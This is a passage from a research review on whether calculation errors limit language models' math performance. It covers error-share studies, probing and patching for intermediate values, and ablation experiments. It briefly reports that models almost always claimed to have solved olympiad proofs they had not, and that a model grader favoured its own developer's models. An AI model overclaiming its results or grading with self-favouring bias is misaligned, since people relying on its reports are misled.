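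This is weak evidence that such errors are hard to fix, because the model may not have used the advice. The scoring also required an exact match, so some answers marked wrong were probably correct but written in another form. Correcting a particular line and having the model continue from there avoids the first problem, because the correction is already part of the solution.

### Published error shares

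Ding and colleagues classified errors by models with about seven billion parameters. They counted 6 calculation errors among 28 on SVAMP and 8 among 42 on GSM8K. Misunderstood questions and faulty logic were more common in both sets.

Yoshida and colleagues sorted the errors into 21 classes. The largest was the use of a theorem where it doesn't apply, with 77 cases, followed by misread figures and tables with 69 and incorrect numerical calculations with 61. There were also 39 algebraic mistakes, 31 miscounts of the members of a set or range, and 4 misjudgments of the size or order of numbers. Together with the incorrect calculations, these make 135 errors in arithmetic and algebra. In another 37 solutions, the model found the right result and then gave a different value as its answer. Fifteen cases weren't real errors, for example because the reference answer was wrong.

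Sun and colleagues sorted the models' errors into 39 categories. Four of the categories are for miscalculations in manipulating algebra, solving equations, simplifying expressions and finding least common multiples. The table shows the combined total for these four categories for three OpenAI models.

| Study | Problems | Model | Share of calculation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | SVAMP | About 7 billion parameters | 21.4% of errors |
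| Ding and colleagues | GSM8K | About 7 billion parameters | 19.0% of errors |
| Sun and colleagues | Four sets, SVAMP to MATH | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.1% of errors |
| Sun and colleagues | Four sets, SVAMP to MATH | GPT-4o | 13.0% of errors |
| Sun and colleagues | Four sets, SVAMP to MATH | o1-mini | 10.5% of errors |
| Yoshida and colleagues, numerical only | MATH | Llama-3.3-70B | 10.5% of wrong answers |
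| Yoshida and colleagues, with algebra and counting | MATH | Llama-3.3-70B | 23.2% of wrong answers |

In all these results, calculation errors are a minority, which counts against the bottleneck claim for these models and problems. But the table doesn't show how the share changes with difficulty. The share of numerical errors on MATH is about half the share of calculation errors on GSM8K, but the model tested on MATH is ten times larger. Including algebra and counting errors raises the MATH share above the GSM8K share, so the direction of the comparison depends on what counts as a calculation error. The GSM8K figure is also imprecise, because it is based on 8 cases out of 42 and has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 33 percent.

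Liang and colleagues produced the wrong solutions in *MathChat* by telling GPT-4 to answer incorrectly. An easy way to do this is to change a number in a correct solution, so a large share of calculation errors in such a collection would be weak evidence about how models fail when asked for correct answers.

Yoshida and colleagues report how failures vary with difficulty and subject. Of the 583 wrong answers, 14 were on problems at the easiest of MATH's five levels and 282 on problems at the hardest. The model failed on 124 of the 479 geometry problems but only 41 of the 1,187 algebra problems. They don't break down the types of error by level, although their labels would make this easy.

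Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's errors across their four datasets. The model made more errors, and more varied ones, on MATH than on SVAMP and GSM8K, but it made algebraic mistakes and misread requirements on all four. Its errors on SVAMP often came from ambiguous questions.

### When the share falls but the rate rises

Calculation errors can make up a smaller share of all errors on harder problems even if the model makes more of them, because other errors can increase faster. The table gives invented results for one model on 1,000 school problems and 1,000 competition problems. Each wrong solution counts once, by its first error.

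| Invented numbers | School | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 50 | 400 |
| First error is a calculation | 20 | 60 |
| Calculation errors as a share of wrong solutions | 40% | 15% |
| Calculation errors per 100 problems | 2 | 6 |
| Calculation errors per 100 solutions without an earlier error | 2.1 | 9.1 |

From school to competition problems, calculation errors fall from 40 to 15 percent of all errors, but the number per problem triples. A perfect calculator could fix the solutions to up to 60 competition problems, compared with at most 20 school problems, so the smaller share doesn't mean that calculation matters less there.

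Even the rate per problem understates the risk of a calculation error, because a solution with a wrong plan can fail before the model calculates anything. Suppose this happened in all 340 competition solutions that failed for other reasons. Then only 660 solutions reached the calculations, and 60 of these, or 9.1 percent, failed there. For the school problems, the same reasoning gives 20 out of 970, or 2.1 percent.

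These figures don't show that the model calculates less accurately in competition problems. If a school solution has 4 calculations and a competition solution has 30, the error rate per calculation is about 0.5 percent in the school problems and 0.3 percent in the competition problems. The model would be slightly more accurate at each step in the competition problems but still make more calculation errors per problem. Researchers should therefore report the numbers of problems, wrong solutions and calculations, as well as the share.

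In real data, too, the share of errors that are miscalculations can rise while their number falls. In the results of Sun and colleagues, the four kinds of miscalculation make up 13.4 percent of the errors of Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8 percent of those of Llama-3.1-70B. The larger model made slightly fewer miscalculations, 16,659 compared with 17,147, on the same problems with the same number of attempts. Its share was higher because its other errors fell by a larger proportion. Llama-3.1-405B made only 8,177 miscalculations, which is 12.5 percent of its errors.

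Better models can make a different mix of errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo misunderstood what a problem required 10,907 times, and o1-mini only 1,699 times. Miscalculations in algebra fell from 8,121 to 1,769. But failures to analyse boundary conditions, such as whether an extreme value is allowed, rose from 1,087 to 2,326. (Sun and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 Turbo made no such errors, but their detailed results list 1,087.) The problems may explain part of this shift. Once a model solves nearly all of GSM8K, most of its remaining errors are on MATH, where boundary conditions probably matter more often.

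### Failures on olympiad proofs

Olympiad problems ask for a proof, so grading them requires reading the whole argument, not just comparing final answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for high-school students. Each model attempted each problem four times, which gave 264 solutions. Four expert judges with experience of national olympiad teams or their selection graded the solutions from 0 to 7, with two judges for each problem. They also classified the first incorrect or inadequately explained step into one of four categories.

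| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | A fallacy or an unjustified leap | Claude 3.7 proved a statement for one index and then used it for all of them |
| Assumption | Use of an unproven or false assumption | o3-mini assumed that a point lay outside a circle |
| Creativity | A fundamentally wrong strategy | o3-mini argued that the wrong player wins a game |
| Algebra or arithmetic | A critical miscalculation | DeepSeek-R1 got a sum of fourth powers wrong |

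The best model, a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42 points. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5 percent. The first failure in a solution was most often a logic error. Models often skipped a crucial step or called it trivial, and they almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues describe the models' algebra and arithmetic as generally strong, with the original DeepSeek-R1 as the main exception.

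That model's wrong sum came up in the fifth problem, which asks for which exponents k a certain expression is always a whole number. For k = 4 and n = 7, the expression is the sum of the fourth powers of 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1, divided by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is divisible by 8. DeepSeek-R1 got 1,894,391, which isn't, and wrongly concluded that k = 4 fails. The mistake can be spotted without redoing the sum, because each number appears twice, so the total must be even.

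The judges would call this an arithmetic error, and it led directly to a false conclusion. But correcting it probably would not have fixed the proof. QwQ, another model in the test, correctly found that the expression is a whole number for every n exactly when k is even. It then gave its final answer as 2, apparently because it treated the answer as a single number. It averaged 0.0 points on this problem, and no model averaged more than 0.3, because most of the task was proving the answer, which the models couldn't do.

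The updated DeepSeek-R1's results are stronger evidence against the bottleneck claim. The judges found no critical miscalculation in its solutions, yet it lost 70 percent of the points and scored zero on three of the six problems. It scored much higher than the original model's 2.0, but better arithmetic may explain little of that gain, because the update could also have improved its reasoning. Some calculation errors could have gone unrecorded because they came after another mistake.

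The models made few calculation errors even where they calculated heavily. The fourth problem is about geometry, and 9 of the 44 attempts solved it, all with long algebraic computations rather than a geometric argument. Most of the failed attempts tried the same approach. In some cases the models used calculation as a substitute for insight, and they did it well enough that it rarely caused the first failure. Error shares measure where solutions fail, so they can't show whether a model relies on its arithmetic mechanism when a solution succeeds.

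Automatic grading would make larger studies possible, but the graders that Petrov and colleagues tried were unreliable. The graders were three models, each given the grading scheme and a correct solution for every problem. Human judges gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. Another model, o4-mini, was closer to the human judges overall but favoured proofs by models from OpenAI, its own developer. A grader that accepts an unjustified step will not record it as the first error, and might record a later calculation instead.

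Newer models do far better on olympiad problems. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's gold-medal result of July 2025. A few months earlier, the best score on the USA olympiad was about 30 percent. But a medal score doesn't show what kinds of errors caused the failures, and one unsolved problem out of six is too few to estimate the share due to each type. Larger collections of proofs exist, such as the Open Proof Corpus, which *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites. To estimate these shares for newer models, experts would have to label the first error in enough failed proofs from such a collection, then correct each error and see whether the model could finish.

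## Probing for intermediate results

A model that answers 20 + 80 + 160 directly may add 20 and 80 first, or it may reach 260 some other way. Researchers can check by probing its activations for the subtotal 100.

If the model solves such a problem with two primitives, one after the other, the intermediate value should be readable from the activations before the final answer. Changing that value should also change the answer. Replacing the 100 with 110, for example, should make the model answer 270. A probe can test only whether the value is readable, so researchers also need an intervention, such as activation patching, to test whether changing it changes the answer.

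### Training and testing a linear probe

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) use probes to find out when models work out the values in problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. Every value is a single digit, so the probe chooses among ten labels:

predicted digit = the digit with the highest score in W · h + u

Here h is the vector in the residual stream at one token position after one layer. W is a matrix with one row of weights for each digit, and u is a list of ten constants. Training adjusts W and u to make the predictions match the correct values as closely as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged.

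Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, token position and variable. They treat a value as computed by the first position where any layer's probe is more than 90 percent accurate. The position matters because, just before the model writes a number, its activations must determine that number, so a probe should succeed there whatever mechanism the model used.

The probe also needs to be tested on sums that did not appear in its training problems. Kudo and colleagues used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and a sum such as 1 + 2 never occurred in both. Otherwise the probe could have memorised that 1 + 2 = 3.

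Another check is to train the same kind of probe on control labels, which assign an arbitrary digit to each pair of numbers, so that 1 and 2 might go with 7. Nothing in the task requires the model to compute these labels, so a probe that predicts them must be working from the inputs. (The same pairs have to occur in training and testing, because a probe can't predict an arbitrary label for a new pair.) Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, ran a similar check on Qwen2.5-7B, one token before the model wrote the sum or difference of two digits. Probes predicted four random functions of the two digits with 99 to 100 percent accuracy, as accurately as they predicted the sum and the difference.

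A probe can do the addition itself, even when it is tested on new numbers. Suppose the vector contains 2 and 3 as separate components x and y. The probe can give each candidate s the score 2s(x + y) − s², which is linear in x and y. The candidates 4, 5 and 6 then score 24, 25 and 24, so the probe correctly predicts 5. It would also predict the correct sum for pairs it has never seen. Researchers therefore need to know the accuracy of a probe that gets only the inputs, which Merin calls the copy ceiling. This ceiling is much lower for the units digit of a sum, which starts again at 0 after 9. In Merin's bare additions, it was no better than chance.

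### Reading layers through the output head

Early decoding passes the vector after an intermediate layer through the model's own output head, which normally scores tokens only after the last layer. The result is roughly the token the model would output if it stopped at that layer. This requires no training, but it finds only what the model already represents in the same way as its next token. A probe can look for any quantity that researchers can label.

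In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied early decoding to GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 44 layers, on prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". When the numbers and the result were at most 99, the correct result appeared as early as layer 26 and became the top prediction around layers 32 to 34. For sums with results up to 520, it appeared around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply only in the last layer.

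Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for easier and harder sums. But a single mechanism could need more layers before a larger answer becomes readable. The averages also include wrong answers, which made up 3 percent of the small sums and 21 percent of the large ones. Comparing layers is more informative when the calculation stays the same. Naganna and colleagues presented the same calculation in three formats and found that answers became readable at a matching layer in each.

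Early decoding can also miss information the model is using. In large additions, the plus sign became a reliable top prediction only at layer 37. Yet replacing the attention output at layer 14 with the output from a subtraction lowered the probability of the correct result by more than 30 percent. In 64 percent of the sums, only one of the two numbers ever appeared as a top prediction, although the model needs both.

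GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12 percent of problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48. In 62 percent of these problems, early decoding showed no more than one of the numbers as a top prediction. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may fail because it is missing inputs. The evidence for this is weak, because early decoding often misses a number even when the model adds correctly.

### When 60 is readable without being computed

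Merin studied word problems such as this one: Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, leaving 30 + 30 − 13 = 47. The model answers without writing the intermediate value, 60. If a probe finds 60, the model may have added first and then subtracted, but the probe result alone doesn't prove it.

However, a probe could recover 60 even if the model never computed it. A model could solve 30 + 30 − 13 by calculating 30 − 13 = 17 and adding 30 to get 47. If its activations then contain 47 and a copy of 13, a probe can recover 60 by adding them. Choosing different numbers doesn't help, because adding c to the correct answer to a + b − c always gives a + b.

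Copies of the inputs are common. Merin made 137 families of ten prompts that were identical except for the last digit of one number. Subtracting a family's average activation removes what the ten prompts share and leaves the effect of that digit. A probe trained on these differences at the prompt's last token identified the digit in new kinds of question. It was right 92 to 97 percent of the time in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, and averaged 79 to 88 percent in three other models.

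An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was right only 12 to 27 percent of the time, where chance is 10 percent. Even with 45,249 training questions, the best one reached only 52 percent. A probe's failure to find a number is therefore weak evidence that the number is absent.

A successful probe is also only weak evidence that the model computed something. Using minimal pairs, Merin probed Ouro-1.4B and could recover a number from an irrelevant sentence about park benches with 96 to 100 percent accuracy, and a colour word with 99 to 100 percent. A probe for a computed value could itself be combining input information of this kind that the model has retained.

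To look for the intermediate value itself, Merin fed Ouro-1.4B the first digit of the answer, the 4 in 47, and examined the activations from which it predicts the 7. In two sets of 7,200 problems, the probes' accuracy in reading a + b was 21 and 22 percentage points above the copy ceiling. They also read a + b better than a − b for all 24 problem templates. But every problem needed a + b, so the model might represent sums more clearly than differences, whichever a problem needs.

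Merin therefore changed the story so that the friend took stickers instead of giving them, and the model needed a − b. The table compares the two versions. The measurement in the lower rows first removes everything in the activations that can be explained by separate codes for a, b, c and the answer's last digit.

| Ouro-1.4B, values modulo 5 | Problems that need a + b | Problems that need a − b |
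|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for a + b above the copy ceiling | 20.7 points | 7.8 points |
| Accuracy for a − b above the copy ceiling | 8.2 points | 26.7 points |
| Share of remaining variance explained by a + b | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Share of remaining variance explained by a − b | 0.4% | 0.8% |

In both versions, the combination that the problem needs is easier to read. The difference in accuracy isn't convincing on its own, because artificial activations that contained random mixtures of the inputs, but neither a + b nor a − b, produced a difference nearly as large. Accuracy also failed a control in which Qwen2.5-7B was certainly about to write the value. The variance measure passed such controls in two models. In Ouro, the needed combination's average lead was 63 percent of the variance it explained. Merin had set the threshold at 30 percent, which was higher than the lead in any of 420 artificial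 cases. The lead stayed above its threshold when Merin also removed carries and borrows.

Even so, the signal made up less than 1 percent of the remaining variance, compared with 11 to 15 percent where a model was about to write the value. It also doesn't solve the original problem, because when the operation changes, the answer with 13 added back changes in the same way as the intermediate value.

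The end of the sentence about the friend avoids this ambiguity, because the model hasn't read the 13 yet and can't have added it back. Merin found no clear running total there. When Merin replaced all activations at the last few tokens of that sentence, the answer changed as predicted in 0.1 percent of pairs, compared with 91 percent when Merin replaced the activations at the second number. The model seems to retrieve the second number later, from that number's own token.

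Merin then tested whether Ouro uses a + b by replacing only the part of the activations that encodes it with the same part from another problem. Replacing the part that encodes the answer, after each of the first three passes through the layers, changed the written digit as predicted in 91 percent of pairs. Replacing the part that encodes a + b did so in about 4 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for a random part of the same size. Merin concludes that whether the model uses a + b is unresolved.

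The intervention does work on some values that a model never writes. For the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", Qwen2.5-7B has to work out the country. Replacing the country's code at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79 percent of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy from layer 12 onwards. But replacing even the entire activation at that token had no effect up to layer 20, so the model wasn't using the country information from there.

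That signal was much stronger than the one in Ouro. In small transformers trained from scratch, Merin weakened the signal used to locate the value until it was about as weak as Ouro's, and the same kind of intervention still worked. The intervention has not been tested on a value that the model itself represents only faintly.

### When sub-answers appear in a chain of thought

Kudo and colleagues tested nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. For the problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, the model copies the two equations, writes B = 5, and then writes A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing these steps, the best probes had 50.5 percent accuracy for the value of B and 17.9 percent for A. Both accuracies later reached 100 percent. Accuracy passed the 90 percent threshold for B in the equation B = 5 and for A in the last equation. All nine models showed this order.

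In problems with three calculations, probes could read the calculated values from Qwen2.5-7B one after another, each in the equation that states it. They could read a value that the problem gave directly, such as B = 2, with 100 percent accuracy before the chain of thought began. Their accuracy for the value of an unnecessary extra sum never passed 44 percent.

The researchers then patched activations from other problems into Qwen2.5-7B, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the problem statement had little effect on the final answer. When the model was about to write B = 5, patching the preceding copy of B = 2 + 3 affected the output. When it was about to write the 5 in A = 1 + 5, patching B = 5 affected the output but patching B = 2 + 3 did not. So the model apparently reads its earlier result from the text instead of recalculating it.

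This supports the view that chain of thought is a series of small calculations, but it doesn't show that the model does those calculations with the same parts it uses for bare sums. Kudo and colleagues also kept the text of the chain fixed while patching, so changes to the problem statement couldn't alter the equations that the model had copied from it.

The probes' low accuracy before the chain is also hard to interpret. When Merin repeated the probing on Qwen2.5-7B, the probe read B with 64 percent accuracy before the chain. At the last token of the prompt, it read one of the two numbers in B's equation with only 59 percent accuracy, although the same number could be read there with 100 percent accuracy using minimal pairs. A 90 percent threshold would therefore miss a number that is present.

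Merin used patching to test what happens without a chain of thought. The problems "A = 1 + B, B = 4 + 2" and "A = 2 + B, B = 4 + 1" both have the answer 7. If the model works out B when it reads B's equation and holds that value until it answers, copying its later activations from the second problem into the first should give 1 + 5 = 6, which is the answer to neither problem.

Merin replaced the activations of every layer at the five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs. When Merin replaced the activations at the number that differed in B's equation, the predicted answer appeared in 88 to 90 percent. In pairs with different answers, replacing the activations at the five tokens gave the other problem's answer in about 8 percent, so the model may carry a weak trace of the answer or its inputs there.

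The numbers' own tokens mattered through layer 23 of 28. Qwen2.5-7B therefore seems to combine the original numbers late instead of passing on a finished subtotal. Similarly, Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B can do a whole three-number addition at the last position. Qwen2.5-7B could still work out B there as a separate step, or it could have memorised answers for combinations of three digits.

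### Intermediate steps and shortcuts in GPT-2

The clearest evidence that a model can compute intermediate results without writing them down comes from a small model. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on problems such as m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22. All arithmetic was modulo 23, and the model had to give the answer immediately. When the equations always appeared in the order needed to calculate the answer, it solved every problem with up to five steps, the longest in its training. It also solved 99 percent of problems with six steps and nearly 90 percent with seven.

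The researchers used activation patching instead of probes. They compared problems that reach the same intermediate result in different ways. For example, "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5" and "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10" both give d = 15. Patching between such problems had strong effects during the first two steps but little effect afterwards. When the value of d differed, the effects continued. The later steps therefore depend on d and not on the numbers that produced it, as expected if the model calculates one step at a time.

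The model behaved differently when the training problems listed their equations in random order. It solved about 40 percent of five-step problems, and its success depended on where the minus signs were. For five-step problems in forward order, accuracy was 92 percent when no variable was subtracted, 20 percent when one was and 4 percent when two were.

Lin and colleagues explain this with a shortcut that adds the numbers, each with the sign it has in its equation. For the problem above, the shortcut gives 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. If the second equation is z = 11 − m instead, the correct answer is still 22, but the shortcut gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23.

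Large models from 2024 had similar trouble when they answered without writing out steps. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent when both later equations subtracted a variable. It did better than that on nine-step problems without such subtractions, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain the failures.

The shortcut still adds and subtracts numbers, and could use the same parts of the model as a bare sum, but it doesn't have to calculate the intermediate values that the problem defines. So if a probe fails to find z, that may be evidence against a particular sequence of steps but not against the reuse claim.

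### From easy problems to harder ones

None of these four studies trains a probe on easy problems and tests it on harder ones. Kudo and colleagues trained new probes for each level of difficulty. Merin's probes, trained on numbers needed to answer a question, also decoded numbers in an irrelevant sentence with 78 to 97 percent accuracy, but the questions were otherwise no harder. Early decoding uses the same output head for small and large sums, but the method involves no training on either.

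A direct test would train a probe to read subtotals in bare sums, such as the 100 in 20 + 80 + 160, and then apply it to harder problems that contain the same numbers. The test must read the model's activations at points where the model is not about to write the subtotal. Just before writing it, the model needs the same output token in both kinds of problem, so the probe could work on both even if different parts of the model calculated the subtotal.

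If the probe succeeded and did better than a baseline given only the inputs, the model would probably be representing subtotals the same way in both settings. This would be evidence that the model reuses the same adder, but not proof, since separate adders could produce results in a common format. Researchers could also replace the subtotal's representation in the harder problem with the representation of 110 from a bare sum. If the answer then rose by ten, the later layers would be using a format shared with bare sums, though different parts of the model could still have computed the subtotal and the bare sum.

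If the probe fails on harder problems, the model may represent subtotals differently there or not compute them at all. The surrounding text may also change the activations so much that the probe can't find a subtotal that is present, as happened with Merin's copied digits. To distinguish these cases, researchers could train another probe on numbers copied from bare sums and check whether it can read numbers copied from the harder problem. If it can't, they can conclude little from the first probe's failure. They could then make minimal pairs of the harder problem by changing 20 + 80 to 20 + 81, 20 + 82 and so on, and look for the subtotal in the differences between activations.

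## Ablating the parts that calculate

A probe can find a subtotal that the model never uses. Researchers can test for use directly through ablation, which means removing part of the model and measuring which tasks get worse. To test the reuse claim, they would remove the parts a model needs for standalone sums and see whether it then gets the same sums wrong inside harder problems.

### Ways to remove a part

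Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero, which can do more damage than intended. Suppose a neuron's activation varies between 2.8 and 3.2 depending on the numbers in the sum. Setting it to zero removes the information about those numbers, but also shifts the residual stream by an amount that later layers were not trained to handle. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average, here 3, which removes the information without causing that shift.

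The average depends on which texts researchers use to compute it. An average over additions still carries the information that the task is an addition, and inserting it into a proof could disturb the proof for that reason alone. Comparing easy and hard problems therefore requires a separate average for each kind of text.

Weight ablation changes the model itself, usually by setting some of its parameters to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared zero with other replacement values in Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. Replacing weights with the average of their whole matrix had almost the same effect as setting them to zero, because the average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. A bigger problem is that weight ablation acts on every token, so it can do harm at many more points in a long solution than in a bare sum, including at tokens where the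 model is only reading the question or writing words.

Removing neurons one at a time can also mislead. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tried this on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The typical effect of a single neuron was smaller than the rounding error, and only groups of about 100 neurons gave repeatable results. In each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects summed to a slight improvement, but removing the whole group made the model worse in 90 percent of cases.

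### Three checks

To check for general damage, researchers should also remove an equal number of randomly chosen parts of the same type. Naganna and colleagues did this when they knocked out the neurons shared by sums in different formats. The check needs several random sets, because a few parts matter far more than the rest and any one set may include or miss them.

Removing certain parts of a model can hurt its mathematics far more than removing random parts, even if those parts aren't specific to mathematics. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies a small set of "keystone" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without them, the model scored zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual mathematics and programming. Removing neurons at random had the same effect only when it took out nearly 10 percent of them.

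Researchers therefore also need to test the ablated model on a non-mathematical task. Ideally the task should require a long answer, because a multiple-choice test can't show whether the model has lost the ability to write out a solution.

It also needs a hard task without calculation, such as the Chomp proof, to show whether the removed parts do more than calculate.

### How the damage should grow

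Suppose a model gets 99 percent of its calculations right, and ablating the parts that do addition lowers this to 90 percent. If harder problems use the same parts, accuracy on each calculation in them should fall just as much. Under the compounding model, accuracy on a problem with n calculations then falls to (0.90/0.99)ⁿ of its original value.

| Calculations in the problem | All correct before ablation | All correct after ablation | Share of accuracy kept |
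|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 90.0% | 91% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 59.0% | 62% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 34.9% | 39% |

The last column is the most useful because other causes of failure cancel out of it. If the model formulates only 40 percent of ten-step problems correctly, and ablation doesn't change this, its accuracy falls from 36 to 14 percent, which is still 39 percent of the original.

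Departures from the curve suggest other causes. If the ablation also makes a fifth of all answers unreadable, problems without calculation keep only 80 percent, and those with one, five and ten calculations keep 73, 50 and 31 percent. If long problems do much worse than predicted but problems without calculation are unaffected, the ablation may have damaged the model's ability to find earlier results in a long text. If five-step problems keep 90 percent, the model may be using other parts to calculate or correcting its own mistakes.

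The precision of the prediction depends on how precisely accuracy on bare sums is measured. If a model gets 90 percent of 200 sums right after ablation, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 86 to 94 percent, so the predicted share of correct answers on problems that need five calculations ranges from about 47 to 73 percent.

### Removing low-curvature weights from OLMo-2

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from reciting passages of its training data. They were not trying to remove arithmetic.

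Their method uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Curvature is high in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes the loss rise steeply. The researchers estimated the average curvature over about 20 million tokens. Directions that many texts depend on have high average curvature. A direction that matters only for one memorised passage may have high curvature for that passage, but its average curvature is low because other passages depend on other directions.

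The researchers split each weight matrix into components and ranked them by average curvature. They kept the highest-ranked components until these accounted for 60 percent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They edited only the matrices that read from the residual stream in the feed-forward blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25. This form of weight ablation removes directions instead of individual neurons.

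The edited model could recite only 3.4 percent of the memorised training passages and 16.1 percent of the memorised historical quotations. It kept 95 to 106 percent of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, 93 to 99 percent on questions with the relevant facts in the prompt, and 74 to 86 percent on questions it had to answer from memory. It kept only 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. The mathematical tests included SimpleMath, a set of bare additions and subtractions with two-digit numbers.

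Merullo and colleagues also tested BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns which individual weights to remove so that a model forgets particular passages. The two edits made the model worse at predicting ordinary text by similar amounts, but affected its mathematics differently.

| Accuracy of OLMo-2 7B | Original | After the curvature edit | After BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
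| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| University-level mathematics (MMLU-Pro) | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| Computer science (MMLU-Pro) | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Sorting words | 13.6% | 13.6% | 0.4% |

BalancedSubnet harmed some language tasks more than the curvature edit did, but it lowered the GSM8K score by only 6.5 points, compared with 22.8 for the curvature edit. General damage therefore doesn't explain the curvature edit's effect on GSM8K. The result for counting objects is less clear, because both edits damaged it badly. BalancedSubnet also isn't a substitute for random removal, because it is trained to preserve performance on ordinary text.

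The logical tasks come closest to a hard task without calculation, but they are short puzzles, not proofs. The apparent improvement on Boolean expressions is about 12 of 250 problems, which could be chance. In Merullo and colleagues' example of an improvement, the model has to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". The edited model correctly answers False, but only because two mistakes cancel out. It groups the terms wrongly and then evaluates "False or not (True)" as True.

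#### Comparing the losses with the curve

After the ablation, accuracy on GSM8K was 66 percent of its original level. If a typical problem has four calculations and nothing else got worse, accuracy on each calculation was about 90 percent of its original level, since 0.90⁴ is roughly 0.66. On the multi-step arithmetic problems, which typically combine eight small numbers in seven operations, accuracy was 40 percent of its original level, or about 88 percent per operation. These per-step rates are close, as expected if both kinds of problem use the same basic arithmetic.

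The results on bare sums don't fit as well. The model kept at most 74 percent of its accuracy on them, and if it had lost that much on each of four calculations in a GSM8K problem, it would have kept only about 30 percent of its accuracy there. The ablation therefore seems to have impaired the calculations in GSM8K less than the bare sums. Many of the GSM8K calculations may be easier than two-digit additions, or the model may also use other parts for them. Testing the same calculations in both settings would help distinguish these explanations.

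It is also unclear what the edit removed. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or may need narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. They also suggest that the deleted components could belong to a sophisticated structure, such as the helix. The edit removed many components at once, so bare sums and GSM8K problems could have relied on different ones.

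#### What one wrong sum can show

Merullo and colleagues illustrate the damage with the sheep problem, which the original model solved correctly. The edited model repeated that solution word for word, including the setup and the multiplications 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, until the final sum, where it wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260.

This example shows that an edit can ruin one calculation without changing the plan, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers chose the example and note that other solutions changed more. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the 22.8-point loss corresponds to about 300 problems. Classifying the first error in every newly failed solution would show how many of these failures began with a false equation.

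The example doesn't show reuse either, because the edited model would also have to fail at 20 + 80 + 160 on its own. If it answered 260, the edit would have damaged something the model needs for that sum only in the longer text.

### Removing whole layers

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Removing some layers made little difference, but removing others caused sharp drops on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, while the ability to summarise news articles stayed largely stable.

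A separate test of calculation used 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked whether the first token of the model's answer was correct. The models didn't have to write any steps, so a failure couldn't come from a broken chain of thought. In Llama, removing layers near the middle substantially lowered accuracy, and these were the same layers whose removal lowered accuracy on GSM8K.

In one word problem, Gary buys 4 chickens, later has 8 times as many, and gets 6 eggs a day from each. The question is how many eggs he collects in a week. A model with a layer removed correctly found that he has 32 chickens, but then wrote 32 × 6 = 364 and 364 × 7 = 2448. The plan is right, but both equations are false, and the correct answer is 1,344.

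Removing layers often makes a model's text repetitive or incoherent, but that doesn't explain these failures. Text quality stayed largely intact around the sharp drops in Qwen's and Llama's scores. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made the text much more repetitive without lowering the scores, because the repetition came after a valid answer.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction of the errors on word problems come directly from impaired arithmetic. The matching layers make this plausible, but a layer is a large part of a model to remove. Each layer in Llama contains 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons, so bare sums and word problems could depend on different parts of the same layer. The layers also do more than arithmetic. For example, removing layer 23 from Qwen made it write many programs with unbalanced parentheses.

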